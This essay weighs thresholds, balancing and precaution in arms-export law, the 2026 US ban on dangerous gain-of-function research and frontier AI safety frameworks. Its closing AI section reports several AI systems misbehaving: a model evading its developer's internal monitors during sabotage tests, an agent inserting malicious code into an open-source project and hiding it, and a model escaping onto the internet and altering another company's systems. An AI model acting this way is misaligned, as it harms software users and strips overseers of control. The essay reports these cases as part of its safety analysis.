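Canada's decisions on arms exports to Saudi Arabia depended on whether officials could connect Canadian equipment to specific abuses. In 2017 videos appeared to show Canadian-made armoured vehicles in a security operation in eastern Saudi Arabia. Canada suspended permits and investigated. In February 2018 the foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, told a parliamentary committee that officials had found no conclusive evidence that Saudi forces had used the vehicles in human rights violations. The foreign ministry began a wider review of Saudi permits later that year, after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The ministry found no credible evidence linking Canadian exports to Saudi violations, and in April 2020 Canada resumed work on new permits.

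Section 7.4, which became law while the wider review was going on, concerns what an export would lead to in future, so a search for proof of past misuse does not quite apply its test. A lack of proof that a Canadian vehicle was used in an earlier abuse is relevant, but it is fairly weak evidence about the next one, especially if outsiders cannot reach the places where abuses might have happened. The EU's Criterion Two is broader and includes evidence that the end user has used "similar" equipment for repression, so footage of another country's armoured vehicles in the same operation would also count. Canadian officials could reply that the words "would result in" in section 7.4 require a causal link between the export and the harm, while the EU's "might be used" does not.

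Canada acted more broadly over Gaza, restricting exports to a destination rather than one type of equipment. In January 2024 it stopped approving new permits for arms exports to Israel, according to Project Ploughshares' *Situating Bill C-233 within Canada's Arms Control Framework*. The organisation, which campaigns for tighter controls, attributes the halt to a substantial risk that recipients could use the arms to violate international humanitarian law in Gaza. The halt did not affect Canadian parts that reach Israel through the United States.

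It also concerned only new permits, which the Act treats differently from existing ones. Under section 7.4, the minister *must not* issue a permit if there is a substantial risk, but section 10 says only that the minister *may* suspend or cancel a permit already issued. The minister may therefore have to refuse a permit for one shipment but be free to let an identical shipment, with the same risk, continue under an earlier permit.

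In November 2025, a government MP defended the system in the House of Commons, saying that Canada had suspended or revoked permits when "credible evidence of misuse has emerged" (speech reproduced on openparliament.ca). The MP also described a framework that "balances" security, international obligations and defence partnerships with commercial ties. That is an odd description of a law that requires refusal above a fixed limit, but Vestner found a similar gap between the thresholds governments report and the way their rules work.

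### The case for a fixed limit

The moral argument for a fixed limit is about complicity. A supplier who arms a force that will probably turn the weapons on civilians shares responsibility for the harm, even if the deal does good elsewhere. Most people would accept this about a gun dealer whose customer has talked about shooting his wife. The dealer cannot justify the sale by giving the profits to a hospital, even if the hospital saves several lives. The wife has a claim not to be shot with a gun the dealer knowingly provided, and the hospital's patients cannot waive that claim for her.

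The EU guide gives this idea a legal basis. Under the usual interpretation of an article common to all four Geneva Conventions, states outside a conflict must not assist violations of international humanitarian law. The guide describes arms exporters as particularly influential because they can withhold the means of committing some of those violations.

A supporter of balancing can answer that the people harmed by a refusal have claims too. In the missile example from the previous section, refusal loses far more lives in expectation than it saves. Anyone who defends refusal there must hold that helping to cause a death is considerably worse than failing to prevent one. This distinction is part of many moral theories but not of expected value reasoning.

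The argument from complicity is also strongest when the supplier knows what the recipient will do. A supplier is less obviously complicit in an abuse that has a 30% chance of happening. Nearly every arms sale carries some chance of abuse, so a government that treated any chance as complicity would have to stop exporting arms. Complicity can therefore explain why there should be a limit, but not where it should be.

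A fixed limit may also protect officials from pressure. The British trade department both promoted exports and decided on licences, and MPs asked how it reconciled the two. If the rules exclude jobs and alliances from the decision on abuses, colleagues who want a sale have fewer arguments for it. The limit can influence recipients too, because an army that expects to lose its supplies over a pattern of unpunished abuse has a reason to prosecute its own soldiers. If strategic importance could offset the abuse, the most valued allies would have the least reason to change.

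Courts can also review whether a government has applied a fixed limit properly. In 2019 the Court of Appeal in England considered British exports to Saudi Arabia for possible use in the war in Yemen. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Department for International Trade, the judges approved most of the process and faulted the government only for not trying to assess whether the Saudi-led coalition had broken international humanitarian law in any specific case. The government had to at least try to decide whether there was a historic pattern of breaches.

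Officials then sorted the allegations into possible violations, unlikely violations and incidents with too little information. They treated every "possible" violation as an actual one in the overall analysis. In July 2020 the trade secretary nevertheless concluded that there was no clear risk, and licensing resumed. The court had usefully corrected the government's method, but the government still decided whether the evidence amounted to a clear risk.

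Legal protection also depends on where the limit is written down. Canada's is in a statute. The British criteria are guidance, and Trevelyan's statement allows for "specific measures" that ministers announce to Parliament, an exception the government later used for F-35 parts. The EU guide leaves member states free to interpret the criteria. It also allows them to consider exports for humanitarian purposes that they might otherwise refuse, such as equipment that would make civilians safer after a war. Exporters and recipients can predict the outcome in extreme cases, but probably not in many cases close to the limit.

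### When the harm is much larger than the benefit

A fixed limit on probability ignores the size of the harm, as with the artillery rockets in the previous section. In the worked example from the first section, each of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of misuse, and one misuse cancels out the benefit of 2,000 legitimate uses. A supplier with a "more likely than not" limit approves them all, because 0.1% is far below 50%, and so accepts an expected net loss equal to the benefit of 1,001 legitimate uses. It would still approve them all if the limit were 10% or even 1%.

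Every fixed limit matches expected value at one particular ratio of harm to benefit. The break-even probability is p* = B / (B + H), which can be rearranged to give:

H / B = (1 − p*) / p*

| Limit on the chance of misuse | Ratio of harm to benefit at which it matches expected value |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 |

A 50% limit gives the same answer as expected value at every probability only if one misuse does exactly as much harm as one legitimate use does good. If the harm is greater, the supplier approves some transfers that do more harm than good on average. If it is smaller, the supplier refuses some worthwhile ones. For example, if a legitimate use does 1 unit of good and a misuse does 0.1 units of harm, the break-even probability of misuse is about 91%. At a 60% chance of misuse, the expected benefit is 0.4 and the expected harm is 0.06,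 but the supplier must still refuse under the 50% limit.

The clear-risk test can be read as refusing all 1,000 requests or as approving them all, and neither reading takes account of how much harm a misuse would do. Taken literally, the test requires the supplier to refuse everyone, because the supplier knows the exact rate of misuse and any recipient might be the misuser. It would require the same if the harm from a misuse were 10 instead of 2,000, although supplying everyone would then produce an expected net gain of 989. If the supplier instead dismisses a 0.1% chance as "purely theoretical", it approves everyone in both cases.

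Criterion Two covers only serious abuses, so defenders of fixed limits can argue that the rules already account for severity. That restriction excludes petty harms, but a "serious violation" could still be anything from the torture of one prisoner to the shelling of a town.

A better reply is to lower the limit as the possible harm increases. A government might refuse above a 10% chance of misuse if the misuse could kill a few people, above 1% if it could kill hundreds, and above a much lower chance if it could kill thousands. British law has something like this for unlisted goods, which do not normally need a licence. An exporter who suspects that dual-use goods may be intended for weapons of mass destruction must apply for one. For ordinary military uses, the equivalent control covers only embargoed destinations, and under the 2021 changes it applies only if the government informs the exporter.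 These rules determine who needs a licence rather than who gets one, but they require less evidence of danger when the possible harm is worse.

However, existing limits are not always stricter for more severe harms. The EU requires stronger evidence to refuse an arms export over aggression against another country ("would use") than over internal repression ("might be used"), although a war between states can kill far more people.

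In the worked example, a limit of 0.05% for harms of about 2,000 would lead the supplier to refuse all 1,000 requests, as expected value recommends. The limit would still be a threshold and not a balancing rule, because it would not depend on the benefit of a particular transfer. If each legitimate use is worth 3 instead of 1, expected value favors approving the requests, as the first section showed, but a supplier with the 0.05% limit still refuses them all. Someone who accepts the argument from complicity may be content with that, while a supporter of balancing will think the refusals do more harm than good on average.

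Defenders might add that the people who estimate benefits often want the transfer to go ahead. If officials value a legitimate use at 10 when it is worth 1, they will calculate a break-even probability of about 0.5% and approve every request. A limit of 0.05% would prevent this mistake, but a limit of 50% would not. The argument therefore supports low limits for very severe harms but gives little support to a single limit that covers everything.

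Very low limits are hard to apply. Reports from the UN and human rights groups can help an official decide whether an army's chance of committing abuses is closer to 10% or 50%. They are much less useful for telling 0.05% from 0.5%, and for a new kind of catastrophe there may be no past cases to count. A supplier that cannot show that the risk is below the limit then has to decide whether to refuse.

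## Precautionary limits on biological research

Under the precautionary rule, a supplier must refuse unless it can show the risk is low enough. The rule comes from the precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up as "better safe than sorry". Supporters of the principle want to avoid repeating the mistake made with asbestos. Regulators often ignored the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time scientists proved the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

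### The weak and strong forms

The weak form of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty does not justify inaction against a serious threat. Governments adopted a version of it in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, when they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Under the weak form, a funding agency may reject a virus experiment that nobody has proved dangerous, but it may also approve it.

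Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, those who create potential risks must prove that their activity is safe (Sunstein, 2003, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*). The state must regulate even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. The agency would therefore have to reject the virus experiment until the laboratory had shown that it was safe.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reports a common charge that the principle is "either vacuous or irrational", depending on its form. According to *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, some critics find the weak form trivial because no one would claim that a precaution requires certainty. The history of asbestos, where officials did wait for proof, suggests that these critics dismiss it too quickly. Still, the weak form gives an agency no guidance on when to refuse, so most of the dispute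 is about the strong form.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Decision theorists have two formal rules for a supplier who knows the range of possible misuse rates but not which rates are more likely. Under *maximin*, the supplier chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Under *minimax regret*, the supplier chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option's result is than that of the best option for the true misuse rate.

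Take the worked example from the first section, with a benefit of 1 from a legitimate use and a harm of 2,000 from a misuse. Suppose the supplier knows only that p, the chance of misuse, is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. For a pathogen experiment, p would also have to include the chance of a laboratory accident. The expected value of supplying one request is:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 2,000 = 1 − 2,001p

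| | Value if p = 1 in 100,000 | Value if p = 1 in 100 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | +0.98 | −19.0 | −19.0 | 19.0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

A supplier following maximin refuses, because the worst outcome is 0 if it refuses and −19.0 if it supplies. A supplier following minimax regret also refuses, because its greatest regret is 0.98 if it refuses and the rate is low, but 19.0 if it supplies and the rate is high.

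The rules can disagree when the range is narrower. If the highest possible rate were 1 in 1,500, the worst-case value of supplying would be about −0.33. Maximin would still favour refusal, but minimax regret would favour supply, because the largest regret from supplying (0.33) would be smaller than the largest regret from refusing (0.98).

Maximin leads to refusal whenever the top of the range is above the break-even probability of 1 in 2,001. To get approval, an applicant has to show that even the most pessimistic credible estimate is below that figure, which is the strong form of the precautionary principle expressed as a number. Minimax regret is milder and, with only these two options, leads to refusal when the *midpoint* of the range exceeds that figure. An expected-value supplier who gave the two ends of the range equal weight would reach the same answer.

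Both rules depend heavily on who sets the range. An opponent of an experiment can change the maximin answer by proposing a higher upper limit, however unlikely, so an agency needs a standard for which estimates are credible. A stricter version of maximin uses single outcomes instead of expected values. The worst outcome of any approval is then −2,000, so the supplier refuses unless misuse is impossible.

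### The United States policy of July 2026

On 20 July 2026 the White House science office approved the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, described it in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit ban on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous.

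A scientist who wants federal money must first check the proposal against seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms
- disrupting helpful immune responses or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
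- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The scientist then has to judge how likely the outcome is and whether the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". These include trade losses in an important farm commodity and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

| Link between the research and a listed outcome | Significant societal harm possible? | Federal funding |
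|---|---|---|
| Seeks it, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it | Yes | Banned |
| "Could potentially" result in it | Yes | Possible after independent review |
| Either of the above | No | Neither the ban nor the review applies |

For research that needs review, the scientist and a committee at the institution fully assess the risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks. A single federal board then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The board must ensure that the work does not fall under the ban, so the applicant has to make the case for safety before receiving any money, which is close to the strong form of precaution. If funded work later appears to meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

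The policy does not define "substantial risk", although the phrase separates a ban from a review. It does define "has the potential" to mean that experts expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results they consider technically possible but highly unlikely. If officials apply this definition to "could potentially", review begins at a non-trivial chance and the ban begins somewhere above it. But the phrases differ, and someone who reads "could potentially" literally could send almost any pathogen experiment to review. A scientist who sees a 5% chance of a more transmissible strain cannot tell from the text whether the project is banned or only subject to review. Canada's arms export law also leaves "substantial risk" undefined, but a minister applies it there, whereas each American applicant must attest to a judgement in writing.

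The "substantial risk" test was new in 2026. Under the executive order that led to the policy, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), research had to "seek or achieve" one of the outcomes to count as dangerous. An experiment that unexpectedly produced a dangerous strain would have met that definition only afterwards. Under the new test, an agency can refuse such an experiment beforehand.

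### The 2024 policy it replaced

The new policy replaced the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which required extra oversight when experts "reasonably anticipated" certain outcomes. The new policy defines "has the potential" in the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", but a positive finding had different consequences under the earlier policy. The 2024 policy was a balancing rule with a threshold. Once experts reasonably anticipated one of the outcomes, the agency had to decide whether the potential benefits justified the potential risks, and it could fund even an experiment that it expected to make a pathogen more dangerous.

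The 2024 policy also covered fewer pathogens. For most of the experiments it covered, it relied on lists of agents that expressly left out the tuberculosis bacterium and HIV. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list to an approach centred on the potential consequences of the research. Without a list, an agency can catch a dangerous experiment on an obscure microbe, but scientists who study familiar diseases must now ask whether the ban applies to their work.

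There was little chance to test the 2024 policy. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and the White House issued the order to revise or replace it on 5 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

### Countermeasures, computer models and private money

A footnote to the definition of banned research makes the ban less absolute than it looks. In it, the United States Government acknowledges that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, which include vaccines and treatments, and calls for weighing this benefit against the possible harm to society. The footnote does not specify who should weigh them or at what stage.

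The ban contains a balancing rule if a large enough benefit can take a project out of the definition; otherwise, the footnote has no effect on the research it is attached to. The official summary supports the first reading, because in it the United States Government describes the banned work as research with the highest societal risks "without commensurate benefits". Two reviewers could therefore agree that an experiment has a substantial risk of producing a vaccine-resistant strain but disagree about whether the ban applies, because one of them expects the experiment to lead to a better vaccine.

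The policy is much less strict about work done only on computers. Scientists may use federal money to develop models and software, and to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor research that combines biology and AI.

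This exemption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the policy, which counts dangerous information as a possible societal harm. A published design for a more transmissible virus could spread as easily as a published experiment. One defence is that a design cannot infect anybody, and that anyone who wants to build the virus still needs laboratory skill and materials, including synthetic DNA from suppliers who may check their customers. This defence would weaken if the skill and materials became easier to obtain.

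The ban also applies only to federal funding, so a company may run the same experiment with its own money, although an institution that receives federal life sciences funding must report such work each year. The government acknowledges in another footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require further legislation. The policy does not cover a foreign laboratory that takes no American money. When one funder refuses to support an experiment, the danger therefore falls only to the extent that others do not fund it instead.

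### The case for precaution

The case for precaution is unusually strong for pathogens because, unlike rifles, they reproduce, so the harm from one accident has no obvious upper limit short of the whole population. If each person infected with an escaped virus infected two others and nothing slowed the spread, the tenth round of infection would include about a thousand people and the twentieth about a million.

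The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025) says the greatest concern is research that can be expected to create more transmissible or more lethal viral strains. It also warns that people can misapply published information, which a laboratory cannot destroy the way it can destroy samples.

Waiting can be valuable because an agency can fund an experiment later but cannot undo its publication. Suppose the chance of misuse is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100. Funding the work now has an expected value of about −9.0, and refusing permanently has a value of 0. If a safety study costing 0.1 could reveal the true rate, the agency could wait for the result and fund the work only if the rate was low. Half the time it would gain 0.98, so the expected value of waiting is 0.49 − 0.1 = 0.39, better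 than either alternative. This argument supports restricting the work until somebody investigates the danger, but not banning it permanently. It fails if no affordable study can tell the two rates apart.

Mirror organisms are perhaps the clearest case. These would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules natural organisms use. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains that they could in theory threaten all life on Earth, and that scientists disagree about whether to ban the research now. There is no accident record to estimate p from. If the harm could be that large, an agency would need very good evidence to treat the risk as acceptable, and waiting for a first accident would defeat the purpose of a precautionary limit.

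Some scientists who know the field well accept much of this argument. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch cautiously supported the 2025 executive order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. He had long called for more oversight of gain-of-function research because it could lead to a pandemic.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein objects that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against unproven risks forbids them all. An agency that funds research on how a flu virus becomes more transmissible risks letting the virus escape. If it refuses, it may face a natural outbreak without a vaccine that the research might have produced.

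This is a serious problem for the strong principle as usually stated, but not for maximin, which cannot forbid everything because some option always has the least bad worst case. The difficulty for maximin is that the earlier table valued refusal at exactly 0. Suppose the research would prevent a natural outbreak that causes a loss of 2,000, and the chance of that outbreak without the research is between 0 and 1 in 50. The worst value of refusing is then −40, compared with −19.0 for funding the research, so maximin favours funding it. Minimax regret does too. Both rules can recommend either choice, depending on which disasters the agency includes.

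Defenders of precaution often reply with *proportionality*: a precaution should suit the size and plausibility of the threat, and should not create a danger as serious as the one it removes. An agency might pay for better containment, require a weakened strain or delay publication before it considers refusing. This avoids the paralysis because the agency can compare its options. But it also gives up some of what made the strong form distinctive, since comparing the danger of acting with the danger of not acting is something close to balancing, though with more weight on the worst cases.

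Another reply is to reserve strong precaution for catastrophes. An agency would then ignore the ordinary harms of refusal, such as a delayed paper or a lost job, and refuse any experiment that carried a credible risk of a pandemic. This works well for mirror organisms, because nobody has identified a comparable catastrophe that would follow from not making them. It works less well for influenza, because natural pandemics are catastrophes too. The agency would have to ask how much a particular experiment contributes to preparedness and whether a safer one would provide nearly as much knowledge. If so, the agency could refuse the dangerous version while losing little preparedness.

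### The dispute over lost preparedness

Scientists raised the practical version of this objection as soon as the 2026 policy came out. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) warned that the policy would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks and that the line between banned and reviewable research was unclear. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, in effect treated refusal as a risk too. He told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of "taking the risk of prohibiting research" (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

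Supporters can point out that the policy permits the development of essential medical countermeasures. Agency heads can also request a review within 30 days in a declared emergency, or when the work is critical to national security, if its potential benefits exceed its risks. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, defended the ban on the principle that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov. But the exceptions only partly address the microbiologists' objections. Vaccine developers often rely on basic research that nobody labelled as countermeasure work when it began, and a review during an emergency comes too late to gain knowledge that takes years to acquire.

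The vague wording may discourage more research than the ban itself does. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous results can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Suppose a laboratory gains 1 from a project but loses 50 if its funding is withdrawn. By the earlier break-even formula, it should drop the project if the chance of that penalty is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A cautious laboratory will therefore avoid experiments that are probably lawful, including some that the federal board would have approved.

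Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought that the government intended to discourage infectious disease research. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes her and Lipsitch, who said that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Lipsitch's comment is probably more telling, because he wants tighter controls and still could not predict what these rules would do.

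Healthcare professionals disagreed about the policy. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), a consultant saw it as reducing biosafety risks while maintaining support for science, but a hospital infection specialist thought ending the funding would undermine "our primary defense". Both made these predictions within weeks of the announcement, when nobody had measured a loss of preparedness or a reduction in accidents. Microbiologists also have an interest in continued funding, much as an arms ministry has an interest in sales, though they may still be right.

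The projects that agencies had already stopped are better evidence. 虎嗅网 reports that the government paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, and halted some antibody studies. NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged work would remain paused until the agency had issued its guidance and the new review board existed. The board was due in October 2026 and the guidance in November.

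Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so the argument from explosive, irreversible harm applies to it less than to a new respiratory virus. A strain that resisted every drug would still be a serious danger, and an agency could reasonably want to review an experiment that might create one. But an open-ended pause goes further than review and makes patients wait longer for better treatments of a disease that is already killing people.

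## Precautionary limits on AI releases

AI companies write most of their own limits on dangerous models. They also have more choices than an agency deciding on a virus experiment, because they can release a model with extra protections or only to some users if they have doubts about it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such policies since 2023.

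### How a capability threshold works

A *capability threshold* is an ability, named by the developer, that would make severe harm much more likely if a model had it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

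The developer then tests whether the model has the ability. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, an internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to get the model to show the ability. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may find a way around refusals.

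Testers may not see a model's best performance, so developers also leave a safety margin. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better tools or techniques. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" to warn staff that a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before its next full assessment.

If the developer finds the ability, or cannot rule it out, it adds safeguards or holds the model back. Failing to find an ability is much weaker than ruling it out. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its test misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the test finds nothing, there is still about an 8% chance that the model is dangerous.

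chance that the model is dangerous and passes = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

chance that the model is harmless and passes = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

chance that a model that passes is dangerous = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.72), or about 7.7%

If safeguards cost 1 and would prevent a loss of 100 from a dangerous model, they are worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. The chance remaining after the test is above that, so the developer should add them even though the test found nothing. With a better test that missed only 1% of dangerous models, the remaining chance would be about 0.3%, and the developer could leave them out. "Cannot rule out" therefore acts as a very low probability threshold, which makes sense when safeguards cost little compared with the harm.

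### What the frameworks require in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not lead to catastrophe. Like strong precaution, this puts the burden of proof on the supplier. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting the recommendations if other developers do not, because it thinks that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of AI development. It commits to maintaining its existing protections against weapons misuse. It also applies a balancing rule by committing to publish Risk Reports, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

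In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). According to the framework, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". It will not deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, but it does not give a number for "acceptable". In judging that risk, it considers the scale and probability of harm but not the benefits.

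Google DeepMind accepts a model's risk if its assessment places the model below all of its thresholds. It allows for doubt mainly through the early alerts, but one threshold also includes doubt in its definition. A model reaches that threshold if it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind considers benefits when choosing safeguards, which should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". For example, it recommends only moderate security against theft for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because stricter security would slow innovation.

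The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR (2025) based its template for company frameworks mainly on the code's safety chapter. Under the template, a developer defines "acceptable" risk itself, decides whether each large-scale risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not. METR does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company could presumably follow the code's outline and still release a dangerous model.

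| Framework | Does doubt count against release? | Do benefits count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes in its advice to the industry, but it does not promise to wait alone | Yes, in each Risk Report |
| OpenAI | Yes, if it cannot rule out that a model is over a threshold | Not in the test for acceptable risk |
| Google DeepMind | Partly, through early alerts | Yes, in the choice of safeguards |
| EU code | Yes, through safety margins | Not in the test as OpenAI applies it |

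### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required it to make the case that a model was far enough from a danger threshold to be released without them. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, which it had been able to do for every earlier model. In one of its trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content, and stronger security against theft of the model's parameters.

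OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having High capability in biology, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its use.

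Anthropic cited a measured effect on people's performance, while OpenAI relied more on the possibility that its tests had missed something. Both companies released their models, with precautions that used some extra computing and blocked some questions from legitimate biologists. This is a far smaller burden than the agencies in the previous section impose when they stop an experiment.

### From doubt to a Critical model in 2026

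In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on those assessments alone. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with the version that separates its own plans from its advice to the industry.

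In August, OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" standard to a more dangerous capability level, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical in computer security. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

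OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra built an attack on a well-protected browser that could run commands on the user's computer once the browser opened a web page. Astra also combined several operating system flaws to turn an ordinary account into one with full control. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

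The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI reported on 1 September that it had restarted that run on 28 August. These pauses were a real setback for a company in a race. But the release came only 27 days after the first public warning, and OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were sufficient.

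OpenAI assumed the worst when it could not rule out the ability, but it accepted some remaining doubt when it judged the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI relied on further layers of monitoring to catch such cases. OpenAI also acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. A supplier who insisted on ruling out danger at both stages could not have released Astra.

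### Graded access

Between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it to nobody, a developer can give different users different levels of access.

The most common arrangement is *hosted use*, in which the developer runs the model on its own servers. Users send requests but never receive the parameters, so the developer can monitor what they do, close an account or strengthen a safeguard after release. The developer can therefore partly reverse a release, which a publisher of virus research cannot do. But it cannot undo harm users have already done, and its monitoring may also stop legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to computer security.

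A developer can also loosen the safeguards for *verified users*. In 2024 Anthropic planned to vet these users on whether they were trustworthy and whether their use was beneficial. A vaccine laboratory might get answers that are blocked in the public version. In the worked example from the first section, a check that caught nine in ten misusers turned a large expected loss into a gain, so even an imperfect check on identity and purpose can be worthwhile.

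The third option is *early access for defenders*. A model that finds security flaws is useful to both attackers and the people who maintain the software. If the maintainers get it first, they can repair some flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. OpenAI released Astra's advanced security abilities first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a more restricted version.

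Under Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, Anthropic went further and did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public at all. It gave the model to large technology and security companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, as well as the Linux Foundation, JPMorganChase and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic reported at the launch that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

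A count of discovered flaws measures only part of the benefit, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair. The volunteers who maintain much open-source software may not be able to keep up with thousands of reports. The choice of partners also matters, because a small hospital that runs old software gains little from Apple's early access unless the repairs reach the programs the hospital uses.

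Graded access needs monitoring even when every user selected is honest, because the model itself may do something nobody asked for. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that an agent using Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then to hide what it had done.

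### The United States government's review

In 2026 the Trump administration began its own safety review of highly capable models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote in August that little was publicly known about it. Participation is officially voluntary, but he considers it "voluntary in name only" because the government could impose export controls on a company that refuses, or intervene in some other way.

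The review apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would seem to exempt it from a review that covers its predecessor. The exemption is hard to justify on precautionary grounds, since a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not one that people have downloaded.

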